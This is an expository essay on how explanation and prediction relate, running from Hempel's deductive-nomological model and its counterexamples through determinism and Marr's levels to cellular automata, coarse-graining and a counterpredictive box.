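# Explanation and Prediction in Complex Systems, and What They Imply for Choice and Self-Models

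## Explanation, prediction and what a full explanation would be

An explanation is an account of why something happened, or why a system behaves as it does, that shows what the outcome depended on. A prediction is a correct statement of an outcome, made before it occurs and on grounds that justify confidence, so a lucky guess does not count. Scientists and philosophers have often treated explanation and prediction as nearly the same achievement, reasoning that someone who understands why the tide rises can also work out when it will rise next.

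If someone knows every rule a system follows, can they necessarily explain and predict everything it does? Astronomers can use the few rules of planetary motion both to explain eclipses and to predict their dates. Meteorologists know the physics of air and water very well, but they cannot say whether it will rain in Paris a year from today.

### Laws, conditions and the event they entail

The answer that shaped the modern debate came from the philosopher Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) starts from small puzzles, such as why the mercury in a thermometer first drops and then rises when the thermometer is plunged into hot water. The heat reaches the glass before it reaches the mercury, so the glass expands, the mercury has more room, and its level sinks. The mercury then warms too, and because it expands much more than glass does, its level rises.

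This account contains statements of two kinds. Some report particular conditions: the tube is made of glass, it holds mercury, the water is hot. Others state general laws about how far glass and mercury expand when heated and how slowly glass conducts heat. Taken together they logically entail that the column will drop and then rise. Hempel and Oppenheim made this the pattern of scientific explanation. With C for the conditions, L for the laws and E for the sentence that describes the event, the pattern is:

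C₁, …, Cₖ together with L₁, …, Lᵣ entail E.

Philosophers call it the deductive-nomological model, where "nomological" roughly means "lawful". It has four requirements. E must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include general laws, and the derivation must depend on them. The premises must be testable by experiment or observation. Finally, the premises must be true, so if a well-supported theory later turns out to be false, then on this view it never explained anything.

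A lunar eclipse fits the pattern well. The conditions are the positions and motions of the sun, the earth and the moon on some earlier date. The laws are those of celestial mechanics, plus the rule that light travels in straight lines. An astronomer can deduce from these that on a certain night the earth will be between the sun and the moon, and its shadow will cover the moon. The same deduction is an explanation if she makes it after the eclipse and a prediction if she makes it before.

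The symmetry thesis holds that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and every adequate prediction as an explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim considered the difference between the two to be "of a pragmatic character", a matter of what the inquirer already knew and when. They accepted that a motorist who says his car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed has not fully explained the accident, since nobody could have predicted it from that information alone. The thesis reflects a view of understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel thought that people understand why an event occurred when they see that, given the laws and the circumstances, it was to be expected.

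Hempel recognized that few everyday explanations look like deductions. When someone says that a lump of butter melted because it was in a hot frying pan, they leave out the laws and many of the circumstances. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, he called such explanations elliptical and thought the omission harmless, because anyone who needed the missing premises could supply them.

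Hempel later saw a gap in the astronomical cases. Newton's theory describes gravity but does not rule out other forces. To predict a planet's position at a given time, an astronomer must therefore assume that only gravity will act on it until then, and this assumption is not part of the theory. So even in the best case of prediction from known laws, the laws and the starting positions are not quite enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Gustav Hempel (1905—1997)* traces the point to a 1988 paper by Hempel.

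### Where explanation and prediction come apart

From the late 1950s, critics attacked the symmetry thesis with examples, several of which are now standard in teaching the subject. Salmon, who took part in the dispute, recounts its history in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*. He divides the examples into those that threaten the claim that explanations could have served as predictions and those that threaten the claim that predictions could serve as explanations.

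Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole threatens the claim that predictions explain. A pole of height h stands on level ground with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon, and it casts a shadow of length h / tan θ. With the sun at 30 degrees, a 10-metre pole has a shadow of about 17.3 metres. The height, the angle and the law that light travels in straight lines explain the length of the shadow. But the arithmetic runs just as well the other way. Anyone who measures the shadow can deduce that the pole is 10 metres high, and the deduction meets all of the model's requirements, yet hardly anyone would accept that the pole is that high because of its shadow. (The height is not a future event, so the case bears on prediction only in a broad sense. Salmon takes the word, for this debate, to cover any inference from the known to the unknown.)

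Hempel gave little weight to examples of this sort. He discussed a pendulum, whose period T depends on its length l and the acceleration of gravity g by the law T = 2π√(l/g), so that a pendulum one metre long takes about two seconds for a full swing. People readily say that the length explains the period, but not that the period explains the length. Hempel asked what justifies the distinction, since nobody can change either quantity without changing the other. Bromberger gave the good answer that a pendulum hanging still may have exactly the same length, so its length cannot depend on its swinging. A deduction can follow the direction of dependence or reverse it, and the model does not distinguish the two cases. The model also allows an eclipse to be explained by the positions of the sun, earth and moon a week later, because an astronomer can deduce from them that the eclipse took place.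 Hempel considered requiring that the conditions come before the event but decided against it.

The barometer example is a more direct objection to the same claim, because its inference concerns the future. Suppose a storm follows whenever a working barometer falls sharply. A forecaster who sees the needle fall has excellent grounds for predicting a storm, but the fall does not explain the storm, because the state of the atmosphere causes both. If the barometer is put in a sealed chamber and the air is pumped out, the needle will fall without any storm. For centuries before Newton, sailors could also predict the tides from the moon's position and phase without knowing why the two were related. Some predictions do not even need a law. In one of Salmon's examples, a man who has tried many figs from one tree and found them all tasteless warns a friend not to bother with the next.

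Hempel came to treat the claim that predictions explain as an open question. He offered the example of Koplik spots, the small whitish spots inside the cheeks that announce measles. A doctor who sees them can predict the fever, but nobody would say that the patient has a fever because of the spots. Hempel hesitated to count this as a counterexample because "spots, then measles" may not be a true law. A small local dose of the virus might produce the spots without the illness. The sealed chamber supports the same defence for the barometer. But if these regularities are not laws, then forecasters and doctors make good predictions without laws, and those predictions still explain nothing.

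Hempel defended to the end his claim that an explanation of an event could also have predicted it. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, is a hard case for this claim. Only people with untreated syphilis develop it, and Michael Scriven, an Australian philosopher and persistent critic of Hempel, pointed out that doctors explain a patient's paresis by the earlier infection. Yet most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis; Salmon puts the share who do at about 25 per cent. The right forecast for any one of them is therefore that he will not develop it, even though the infection seems to explain the paresis if he does.

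Salmon points out that the paresis example counts only against a wider version of the thesis, one that includes the statistical explanations Hempel analysed in the 1960s. In those explanations, the premises need only make the event highly probable, as when doctors explain a patient's recovery from a streptococcus infection by citing treatment with penicillin. The 1948 model requires the premises to entail the event. "This man had untreated syphilis" does not entail "this man developed paresis", so the account never qualified as an explanation under that model.

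Hempel replied that the infection alone does not explain the paresis. It is a necessary condition, and a necessary condition need not explain an outcome. Only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but nobody explains a man's win by pointing to his purchase. Hempel also explained why such accounts still feel explanatory. Strong ultraviolet light gives skin cancer to some people and spares others. Suppose that those who get cancer are sensitive to radiation in some way that no test can yet detect. When an exposed person develops cancer, the cancer is evidence that he was sensitive. His sensitivity and exposure together explain the cancer, and a doctor could have predicted it from them had there been a test. Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing because the event is an indispensable part of the evidence for one of the premises that explain it. The thesis then survives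 in conditional form, as the claim that someone who had known the premises beforehand could have predicted the event.

The reply is clever, but it works only where there is a hidden factor to find. If chance partly settles which patients develop paresis, no further premise would have reversed the forecast. The reply also assumes that an explanation must show why the outcome was to be expected, which one need not accept. If an explanation instead shows what an outcome depended on, untreated syphilis explains why this man has paresis and his healthy neighbour does not, but not why he has it when another untreated patient does not. Holding a ticket seems not to explain a lottery win because anyone who asks about a winner usually wants to know why he won and the other ticket holders lost. Scriven went further and claimed that people can explain some human actions that nobody could have predicted.

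In *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), the statistician Galit Shmueli made a related distinction between explanatory modelling, which tests causal hypotheses, and predictive modelling, which aims to forecast new observations accurately. She showed that the best model for one purpose need not be the best for the other.

### Determinism

Hempel's hidden factor raises the question of whether such a factor always exists. Determinism is the thesis that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time fix its state at every later time. In a music box, for example, the pins on the cylinder, the steel comb and the spring determine every note before the first one sounds. The notes are fixed even though a listener who has never seen the cylinder cannot predict the next one.

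The definition of determinism covers the whole world because outside events can interfere with any smaller part of it, as when a music box falls off a table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of a woman who looks up at night, notices the light of Sirius and decides to stay outdoors a little longer. A month earlier that light had not yet entered the solar system, so even the complete state of the solar system at that time could not have fixed her decision. The description would have to include everything within a light-month. Philosophers usually define determinism in terms of entailment, as the claim that a complete statement of the facts at one time, together with the laws, entails every later truth. *What is Determinism?* argues that this is a mistake and that the definition should explicitly mention natural necessity. On either definition,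 determinism is a claim about what fixes the future, and it leaves open whether anyone can find out what that future will be.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace conflated explanation and prediction in a famous passage. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could analyse all of it. Nothing would be uncertain to such a mind. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, according to mathematical work of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, no intelligence that is itself part of a world like ours could have the computing power to predict that world's future. In a chaotic system, where tiny initial differences grow into large ones, a finite predictor may fail even with a small part of the world over a limited time.

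A process can also be predictable without being deterministic. The law of radioactive decay is statistical, so nobody can use it to say when a given carbon-14 atom will decay. But about half of any large number of these atoms will decay within 5,730 years, which lets archaeologists date charcoal. The encyclopedia concludes that, for finite predictors, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all".

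### Levels of description and self-models

The carbon atoms also show that the same thing can be unpredictable in one vocabulary and predictable in another. A level of description is a vocabulary for describing a system, such as particles, neurons, algorithms or beliefs. Marr (1982), a founder of the computational study of vision, gave the example of gas in a bottle. One could describe the gas by listing the position and speed of every molecule, but physicists use temperature, pressure and density instead. This is called coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed description with one that groups many detailed states together. An enormous number of molecular arrangements share one temperature and one pressure. Someone who wants to know whether the bottle will burst when heated needs to know the pressure, but not the position and speed of every molecule. Marr asked only that the two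 descriptions agree in principle, and accepted that linking them in every detail may be impractical.

Hempel and Oppenheim's model applies equally at every level. They applied it to the fall in cotton prices in the autumn of 1946. Newspapers attributed the fall to a big speculator in New Orleans who began to sell and to smaller ones who panicked and followed. The laws in that explanation concern supply, demand and the behaviour of frightened investors. Hempel and Oppenheim admitted that nobody could yet state these laws precisely, so they counted the explanation as incomplete, as most explanations of human behaviour still are.

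For systems that process information, Marr distinguished three levels, and he introduced them with a supermarket cash register.

- **Computational theory** covers what the device does and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should not matter, nor should paying for them in two piles, and a refund should cancel a purchase. Marr notes that these conditions together define addition.
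- **Representation and algorithm** covers how the device does it. The register might use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry when a sum exceeds nine. With binary digits the procedure would look different and the bill would be the same.
- **Hardware implementation** covers what physically carries the procedure out, whether gears, transistors or a child with a pencil. Marr mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays an unbeatable game of noughts and crosses.

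The levels constrain one another only loosely, and Marr warned that people often look for an explanation at the wrong one. The physical machinery of the eye mainly explains the after-image that follows a glance at a light bulb. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Some network in the brain presumably switches between two stable states, but a full explanation also has to include the fact that the drawing fits two different solid shapes equally well. Predictions also depend on the level. A cashier who knows only that the register adds can predict every total it will print, though not what it will print once a gear has worn down. Mechanistic interpretability, research that explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal computations that produce it, works mostly at the level of representation and algorithm.

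A self-model is a representation of a system that the system itself holds and uses to produce its behaviour. For example, a phone has a self-model if it keeps an estimate of its remaining charge and dims its screen when the estimate falls below 20%. The serial number printed on its back is also information about the phone, but it isn't a self-model because it has no effect on what the phone does. The definition is minimal and does not require consciousness.

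Marr's remarks on representation also apply to self-models. Every representation makes some information explicit and pushes other information into the background. Decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but harder to see whether it is a power of two, which is obvious in binary. The phone's estimate makes its charge explicit and omits nearly everything else about the phone. The estimate can also be wrong. An old phone, for example, may shut down while it still shows 15 per cent. A system can therefore have a self-model without containing an explanation of itself, or even a reliable forecast.

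### Three meanings of "full explanation"

How much an explanation must contain depends first on what it is meant to explain. Sigmund Freud once found that he had written "Thursday, October 20th" among his notes for September, and he attributed the slip to his wish that a patient due on that October day would come sooner. Hempel observed that even if we accept Freud's theory, the wish explains only why he made some slip that expressed it, not why he made this particular one. Hempel called such an explanation partial. A deductively complete explanation accounts for the event exactly as the question describes it. Completeness in this sense can be easy to reach. If someone heats a copper rod and stretches it at the same time, either cause is enough to explain why the rod grew longer, though neither alone explains by how much.

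Once the question is settled, someone who says that a full explanation is possible may still mean three different things.

They may mean that *sufficient conditions exist*, meaning that laws and facts settle the outcome whether or not anyone ever learns them. If determinism is true, such conditions exist for every event that follows an earlier state of the world, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this leaves the first state, if there was one, without a reason. If radioactive decay is a matter of chance, no such conditions exist for the moment a particular atom decays.

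They may mean that *an inquirer inside the world can obtain them*. In classical physics every molecule in the bottle has a definite position and speed, but no instrument could record them all. It also matters when the inquirer obtains them. In Hempel's skin cancer case, the doctor learns of the patient's sensitivity only from the cancer, so the sensitivity can help explain the cancer but could not have helped the doctor predict it.

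Or they may mean that *a human can follow the account*. Suppose someone did record every molecule, and a computer deduced from the record, collision by collision, that the bottle would burst. The deduction could meet all four of Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements, but nobody could read it all, and a reader who tried would probably never notice that the bottle burst because heat had raised the pressure. Hempel deliberately set this matter aside, arguing against Scriven that words like "comprehensible" belong to the psychology and pragmatics of explanation, not its logic. That is reasonable for a theory of logical form, but most people who ask why something happened want an answer they can understand.

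A lunar eclipse can be fully explained in all three senses, so it makes it seem that knowing the rules guarantees both explanation and prediction. For computer programs, people who hear a forecast of their own choices, and language models, at least one sense of "full explanation" fails. The question in each case will be whether there are no sufficient conditions, nobody inside the world can obtain them, or the explanation exists but no human can follow it.

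## Simple rules whose results are hard to predict

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update their colours at the same time, one step after another, by the same fixed rule. Anyone can write down the whole rule and starting state, and nothing outside the grid interferes. If knowing a system's rules is enough to predict its behaviour, it should be enough for a system like this.

The simplest kind, the elementary cellular automata, have a single row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns a result to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who began to study them systematically in the early 1980s, numbered them by reading the eight results as a binary number. The results for Rule 30 are 00011110, which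 is 30 in binary:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cell's next colour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the starting row has one black cell. That cell has the pattern 010, so it stays black. The cell on its left has the pattern 001 and the cell on its right has 100, so both turn black. One step later the middle cell has the pattern 111 and turns white. The first five rows are:

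```
row 0   0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
row 1   0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
row 2   0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0
row 3   0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0
row 4   1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

Further down, regular stripes form along the left side of the triangle, while the right side stays irregular. The centre column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, passes the standard tests of randomness. For many years, Wolfram's software Mathematica used Rule 30 to generate random integers.

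### Shortcuts and their absence

For some rules, we can calculate a later row without drawing all the rows before it. Under Rule 128, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black at the previous step. A run of 1,000 black cells therefore loses one cell at each end at every step. After t steps it has 1,000 − 2t cells left, so it vanishes after 500 steps.

Wolfram claims that many rules have no such formula. He calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its later states much faster than by running it. He wrote in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that predicting such a process takes "as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". He sorted the rules into four classes by their typical behaviour. Class 1 rules settle into a uniform state, and class 2 rules settle into repeating or nested patterns. Class 3 rules produce patterns that look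 random, and class 4 rules produce small structures that move and collide against a regular background. He conjectured from computer experiments that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible, and that irreducible processes are also common in nature.

A pattern can look disordered and still be easy to predict. Rule 90 makes a cell black when exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and from a random starting row it looks as disordered as Rule 30. But a cell's colour after 1,024 steps depends only on the two starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right. It is black if exactly one of them was black and white otherwise, so its colour can be found without computing the million or so cells in between.

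Nobody has proved that Rule 30 has no shortcut. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered money for answers to three questions about its centre column, including whether computing the nth cell takes at least n computational steps. This is a modest lower bound, since filling in the triangle cell by cell down to row n takes about n² steps. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a project page by amateur mathematicians, listed all three questions as open in October 2026.

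Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, which means that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation that any computer can. The starting row serves as the input, and the rows that follow are the computation. Alan Turing discovered in the 1930s that no single algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. Because Rule 110 is universal, there is also no single algorithm that can tell, for every starting row, whether the rule will ever reach a state in which nothing more happens. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable.

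Undecidability differs from irreducibility. There may be no method for deciding whether a given row will ever settle down, but we can always find the colour of the centre cell in row one million by running a million steps. Irreducibility concerns how long it takes to answer this second kind of question. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) defines it as the requirement that, for almost all starting states, any algorithm needs time at least proportional to the number of steps. Universality makes irreducibility plausible for Rule 110, because a shortcut that worked for every starting row would speed up every computation that a row can encode. Shortcuts can still exist for particular rows, such as an all-white row, which stays white for ever.

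In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) examines several precise definitions of irreducibility and argues that each rules out prediction only under extreme demands, such as covering every case, reaching infinitely far ahead or getting every detail right. No science meets those demands, and weather forecasts are useful even though they are only fairly accurate for a few days.

A faster machine can also predict an irreducible process, but it can't skip the intermediate steps. If one laptop displays a new row of Rule 30 every second, a second laptop can compute row one million within the hour, more than eleven days before the first one shows it. That result is a prediction in the full sense because it is correct, early and well founded.

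### Does a step-by-step run explain anything?

The philosopher Mark Bedau used this idea to define emergence. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, he calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the complete facts about the parts, but only by simulating the system, working through every local interaction in order.

His main example is the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton that the mathematician John Conway devised. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Three living cells in a line flip between vertical and horizontal for ever. The glider, a pattern of five cells, reappears every four steps one place further along the diagonal. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, spreads wildly,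 throwing off debris and gliders. People had to run it to find out whether it would grow for ever, and it stopped growing after 1,103 steps.

Bedau insists that the restriction does not depend on human limitations. Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. If someone later finds a shortcut, the property was never weakly emergent. This makes the definition objective but hard to apply, since Bedau offers no proof that the R pentomino has no shortcut. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* records two complaints from other scholars. Epstein saw in the idea an attempt to preserve a "mystery gap" between the small scale and the large, and Wilson objected that a definition based on what people can derive describes their knowledge and not the world. Bedau can answer Wilson that whether a derivation exists does not depend on who knows it. Epstein's complaint seems misplaced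 because the run shows exactly how the cells produce the result.

Such a run is an exemplary explanation by Hempel and Oppenheim's standard. The update rule serves as the law, the starting pattern gives the conditions, and together they entail the outcome. The run also satisfies the symmetry thesis, because the same derivation predicts the outcome if someone completes it before the outcome occurs. It shows, cell by cell, what the outcome depended on, but it may leave out the most useful part of an explanation.

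Bedau brings this out with two streams of gliders. In one case an irregular mess of cells happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders along the same path. The histories of the individual cells are the whole explanation, and there is nothing more general to find. In the other case a glider gun emits the six. A gun is a pattern that fires gliders at regular intervals for as long as nothing disturbs it, and many different arrangements of cells are guns. Here too the cell histories entail the outcome. But someone who reads through them without recognizing the gun will not learn that a different gun would have produced the same kind of stream, or that a seventh glider is coming. Traffic works the same way. When a transit strike puts too many cars on the road and everyone at the office is late, a record of which car blocked which explains each late arrival but obscures the fact that they would have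 been late with other cars in the jam. (Whether the jam counts as a cause in its own right is a further question about higher levels.)

General patterns can also give predictions without explanations. Bedau describes a variant of the Game of Life in which a cell, living or dead, is alive at the next step only if exactly three neighbours are alive now. Random starting patterns soon collapse into a few small still or blinking shapes. Anyone who has watched this often enough can confidently predict that the next random pattern will do the same, much as sailors predicted the tides before Newton. But they have to run the pattern to find out which shapes will remain and where.

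A derivation can be complete and checkable without anyone understanding why its conclusion holds. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of computer-verified code, and that an attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they still cannot say why. The run of a cellular automaton is simpler, since every step applies the same eight-entry table, but a very long run also fails to show why its result holds.

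### Grouping cells into blocks

Physicists rarely want the position of every molecule, so the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked whether hard automata become easy for someone who wants less detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single coarse cell. A projection P fixes which block patterns become which colour. They then looked for a second, coarse rule B that follows the original rule A exactly, in the sense that for every starting row x

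P(Aᴺ(x)) = B(P(x)).

The left side of the equation describes running the original rule for N steps and then grouping the cells into blocks. The right side describes grouping the cells first and then running the coarse rule, B, for one step. If the equation holds, the two operations are said to commute, and anyone interested only in the blocks can run B without tracking the original cells. B will give correct answers however many steps it runs.

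Rule 128 with blocks of two cells can be worked out by hand. A block counts as black only if both its cells are black. Under Rule 128, a cell is black after one step if the three cells centred on it were black, and after two steps if the five centred on it were. Both cells of a block are therefore black after two steps exactly when six cells in a row were black at the start, and those six cells are the block and its two neighbouring blocks. So a coarse cell is black at the next coarse step exactly when it and both its neighbours were black, which means the coarse cells also follow Rule 128.

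```
                cells                  blocks
start           00 11 11 11 11 00      0 1 1 1 1 0
after 1 step    00 01 11 11 10 00
after 2 steps   00 00 11 11 00 00      0 0 1 1 0 0
```

The same example shows what the coarse description leaves out. If the first block is 01 instead of 00, the black run is one cell longer on the left, and after two steps the second block is also 01 instead of 00. Both 00 and 01 are white in the coarse description, so this change doesn't alter the coarse row at the start or at the end.

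Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including members of all four classes. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. Blocks of two cells and two coarse colours were enough for about a third of the rules. They checked every two-colour projection for blocks of up to four cells, but a block of N cells has 2 to the power 2ᴺ candidates, which is 65,536 for four cells and about 4 billion for five. For larger blocks they used another search, which merges a few block patterns at a time and allows more than two coarse colours. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) used a better algorithm to search all pairs of elementary rules for blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six, but none for the 16 exceptions.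 Nobody knows whether those rules have no coarse version at any block size or only at the sizes people have tried.

A success rate of a third at the smallest block size is surprisingly high, because the equation imposes many more conditions than the projection has free choices. Only about one random four-colour automaton in 16 million has a two-colour coarse version. Israeli and Goldenfeld suggest that the rules for blocks are far from random. The table for blocks of N cells has 2³ᴺ entries, but they all follow from the same eight results, so the table contains more regularity relative to its size as the blocks get larger. Israeli and Goldenfeld support this with numerical experiments but do not prove it.

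Rule 146 shows how a disorderly rule can become easy to predict. It makes a cell black for the patterns 001, 100 and 111, and its output looks random. If the cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as black only when all three of its cells are black, the rule for the blocks is Rule 128. Three black cells in a row can arise under Rule 146 only from five in a row one step earlier, because the patterns 001 and 100 never produce more than two adjacent black cells. Long black runs therefore shrink by one cell at each end, as they do under Rule 128, regardless of what happens to shorter runs. All the disorder is in features less than three cells wide, which the grouping discards.

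The coarse rule's predictions are exact because they leave out most of what the cells are doing. In a random starting row, about one block in eight is black. After one coarse step, a block is black only if nine cells in a row were black at the start, which happens about once in 512. After two coarse steps, the figure is about one in 33,000. The coarse row is soon almost empty, while the cells underneath go on changing in complicated ways.

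Other groupings discard only distinctions that make no difference to a rule's long-run behaviour. Using blocks of twelve cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could drop 1,131 of Rule 110's 4,096 block patterns in this way. The resulting automaton is as complex as Rule 110 and no easier to predict in the long run. Getting a simpler class of behaviour requires giving up distinctions that do affect the individual cells. This can be worthwhile, as with Rule 184, a model of one-lane traffic in which a car moves forward whenever the space ahead is free. Counting the cars in each pair of cells gives a coarse rule with three colours that still shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

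Given how Israeli and Goldenfeld define irreducibility, their examples prove less against it than they seem to. They call an automaton irreducible if no finite computation can predict its behaviour in the infinite long run, and then use "irreducible" and "undecidable" interchangeably, they say for lack of a better choice. Wolfram's claim was instead about speed. No one has shown that Rule 146 is irreducible in either sense. Rule 110 is undecidable, but the simple coarse rule they found for it turns every row white in one step. It works because Rule 110 can never produce the pattern 01010, so a projection that counts only this pattern as black finds no black blocks after the start. In their earlier report, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), they concede that this example is trivial and that they know of no other proven case among the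 elementary rules. They add an artificial one, an automaton whose cells each carry a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. The digits are easy to predict if the letters are ignored.

So Tabatabaei Ghomi goes too far when he says that irreducibility disappears in a coarse-grained view, however one defines it. It disappears only in some coarse-grained views of some rules. The experiment does show that whether a system is predictable depends on which facts one wants to predict.

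### When part of the mechanism is out of sight

Everyone who runs Rule 30 can see every cell. A much simpler mechanism becomes hard to predict when an observer sees only its output. Consider a source with two internal states, A and B, that prints a 0 or a 1 at each step:

- From A it stays in A or moves to B, with probability 1/2 each, and prints 0 either way.
- From B it stays in B and prints 0, or moves to A and prints 1, again with probability 1/2 each.

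*The Ammann Hypothesis*, a forum post, uses a source of this kind to show that predicting a sequence can require a much more complex mechanism than generating it. The post then proposes that free will is a failure of self-prediction.

An observer who sees a 1 knows that the source is now in A, but a 0 leaves the state uncertain, because three of the four moves print 0. Let b be the observer's probability that the source is in B. The chance that the source next prints 0 and ends in B is (1 − b)/2 + b/2 = 1/2, and the chance that it prints 0 at all is 1 − b/2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B after a 0 is the first divided by the second, or 1/(2 − b). Just after a 1, b is 0. Successive zeros then raise it to 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, or n/(n + 1) after n zeros.

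The source prints a 1 only from state B, and it does so half the time it is there. The chance that the next symbol is a 1, n zeros after the last 1, is therefore n/(2(n + 1)). This is 0 immediately after a 1, 1/4 after one zero and 1/3 after two, and it approaches 1/2 without reaching it. The correct forecast is different for every n. A predictor built like the source, as a machine that moves between a fixed set of states, would therefore need infinitely many states to give the correct probability every time, even though the source has only two.

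One reader of the post objected that a predictor can count the zeros since the last 1 and put that number, n, into the formula, using memory that grows only with the logarithm of n. A slightly imperfect predictor needs even less memory. The chance that at least n zeros follow a given 1 is (n + 1)/2ⁿ, or about one in 50,000 for n = 20. A 21-state machine that stops counting at 20 will therefore hardly ever differ from the ideal predictor, and when it does, its probabilities will be off by less than 0.03. As with coarse-graining, most of the difficulty comes from requiring perfect predictions.

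Other gaps between generating and predicting are harder to close. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a list in which each line shows the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Someone writing the list picks two primes and multiplies them, but someone predicting the rest of a line from the product has to factor it, which is far harder when the primes are large.

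### Which full explanations remain

One black cell and a table of eight results are sufficient to determine any cell in Rule 30, however far down it is. A computer can derive the result from them, but a human cannot follow the whole derivation. The triangle above row 1,000 contains a million cells, and although a patient reader could check any one of them, nobody could take in how they combine. A shortcut would change this, and nobody has ruled one out for Rule 30. The R pentomino's derivation is also too long for a human to follow as a whole, but a person who recognizes a glider gun can follow why it keeps producing gliders.

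It is harder to tell whether a given row of Rule 110 will ever settle down. The rule and the row determine the answer, so sufficient conditions exist here too. A long enough run will show that the row settles if it does, but no finite run can show that it never will, and no general method can decide the question for every row. Someone may therefore know all the conditions and still be unable to derive the answer.

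For Rule 146 in blocks of three, people can find sufficient conditions, and the whole account fits in a few lines. It explains why a wide run of black cells shrinks and vanishes, but it doesn't cover the narrower patterns, which can be found by running the rule.

The two-state source is hard to predict for different reasons. If its moves are truly random, nothing determines in advance whether it will print 0 or 1 from state B, and an observer who sees only the output usually cannot tell which state it is in. But a person can easily understand why a 1 becomes more likely with every 0.

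## A machine that does the opposite of what is predicted

Rule 30 is hard to predict because many steps lie between the rule and a distant cell. Prediction can also fail when there is only one step. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a prediction of which light the box will flash, and the box flashes the other one. A hobbyist could build one in an afternoon, and a computer program of a few lines can do the same thing with words on a screen.

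A system is counterpredictive if, when given a prediction of its behaviour, it does something else. A machine can do this by turning each input into a fixed output, as a doorbell does, so it needs neither chance nor free will.

The box is puzzling when considered alongside the all-knowing intelligence that Laplace imagined. Suppose determinism is true, and a predictor in the world knows the laws and the complete state of the world at some earlier time, and never miscalculates. The predictor should be able to work out which light will flash. But it has to enter its answer into the box, and whichever colour it enters, the other light will flash. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

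### Why every entry is wrong

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce the puzzle to a few short equations. Let 0 stand for red and 1 for green. At a fixed time the predictor must write down a prediction, P. The box then reads P, and at a later time it flashes a light, A. The predictor succeeds if

P = A.

But the wiring of the box ensures that

A = not-P.

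Together these give P = not-P, which no value of P satisfies.

The laws still fix everything that happens. Suppose the predictor's program includes the rule "if there is no solution, write 0", where 0 stands for "red". Then it will write "red", and the box will flash green. Anyone who knows the rule can foresee this, including the predictor. But the predictor still can't write a correct prediction, because if it wrote "green" instead, the box would flash red.

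The flash also has a full explanation in all three senses. The wiring and the entry are sufficient conditions for it, an engineer can discover both, and a child can follow the account. The flash is as easy to explain as an eclipse and much easier than Rule 30. Prediction fails only when the predictor has to give the prediction to the box.

Giving a system a prediction does not always spoil the prediction. Rummens and Cuypers write the general case as P = f(P), where f describes how the system responds to what it reads. A device with two lights can respond in four ways:

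| Device | Flashes after "red" | Flashes after "green" | Correct entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | red | green | both |
| Always red | red | red | "red" |
| Always green | green | green | "green" |
| Opposite | green | red | none |

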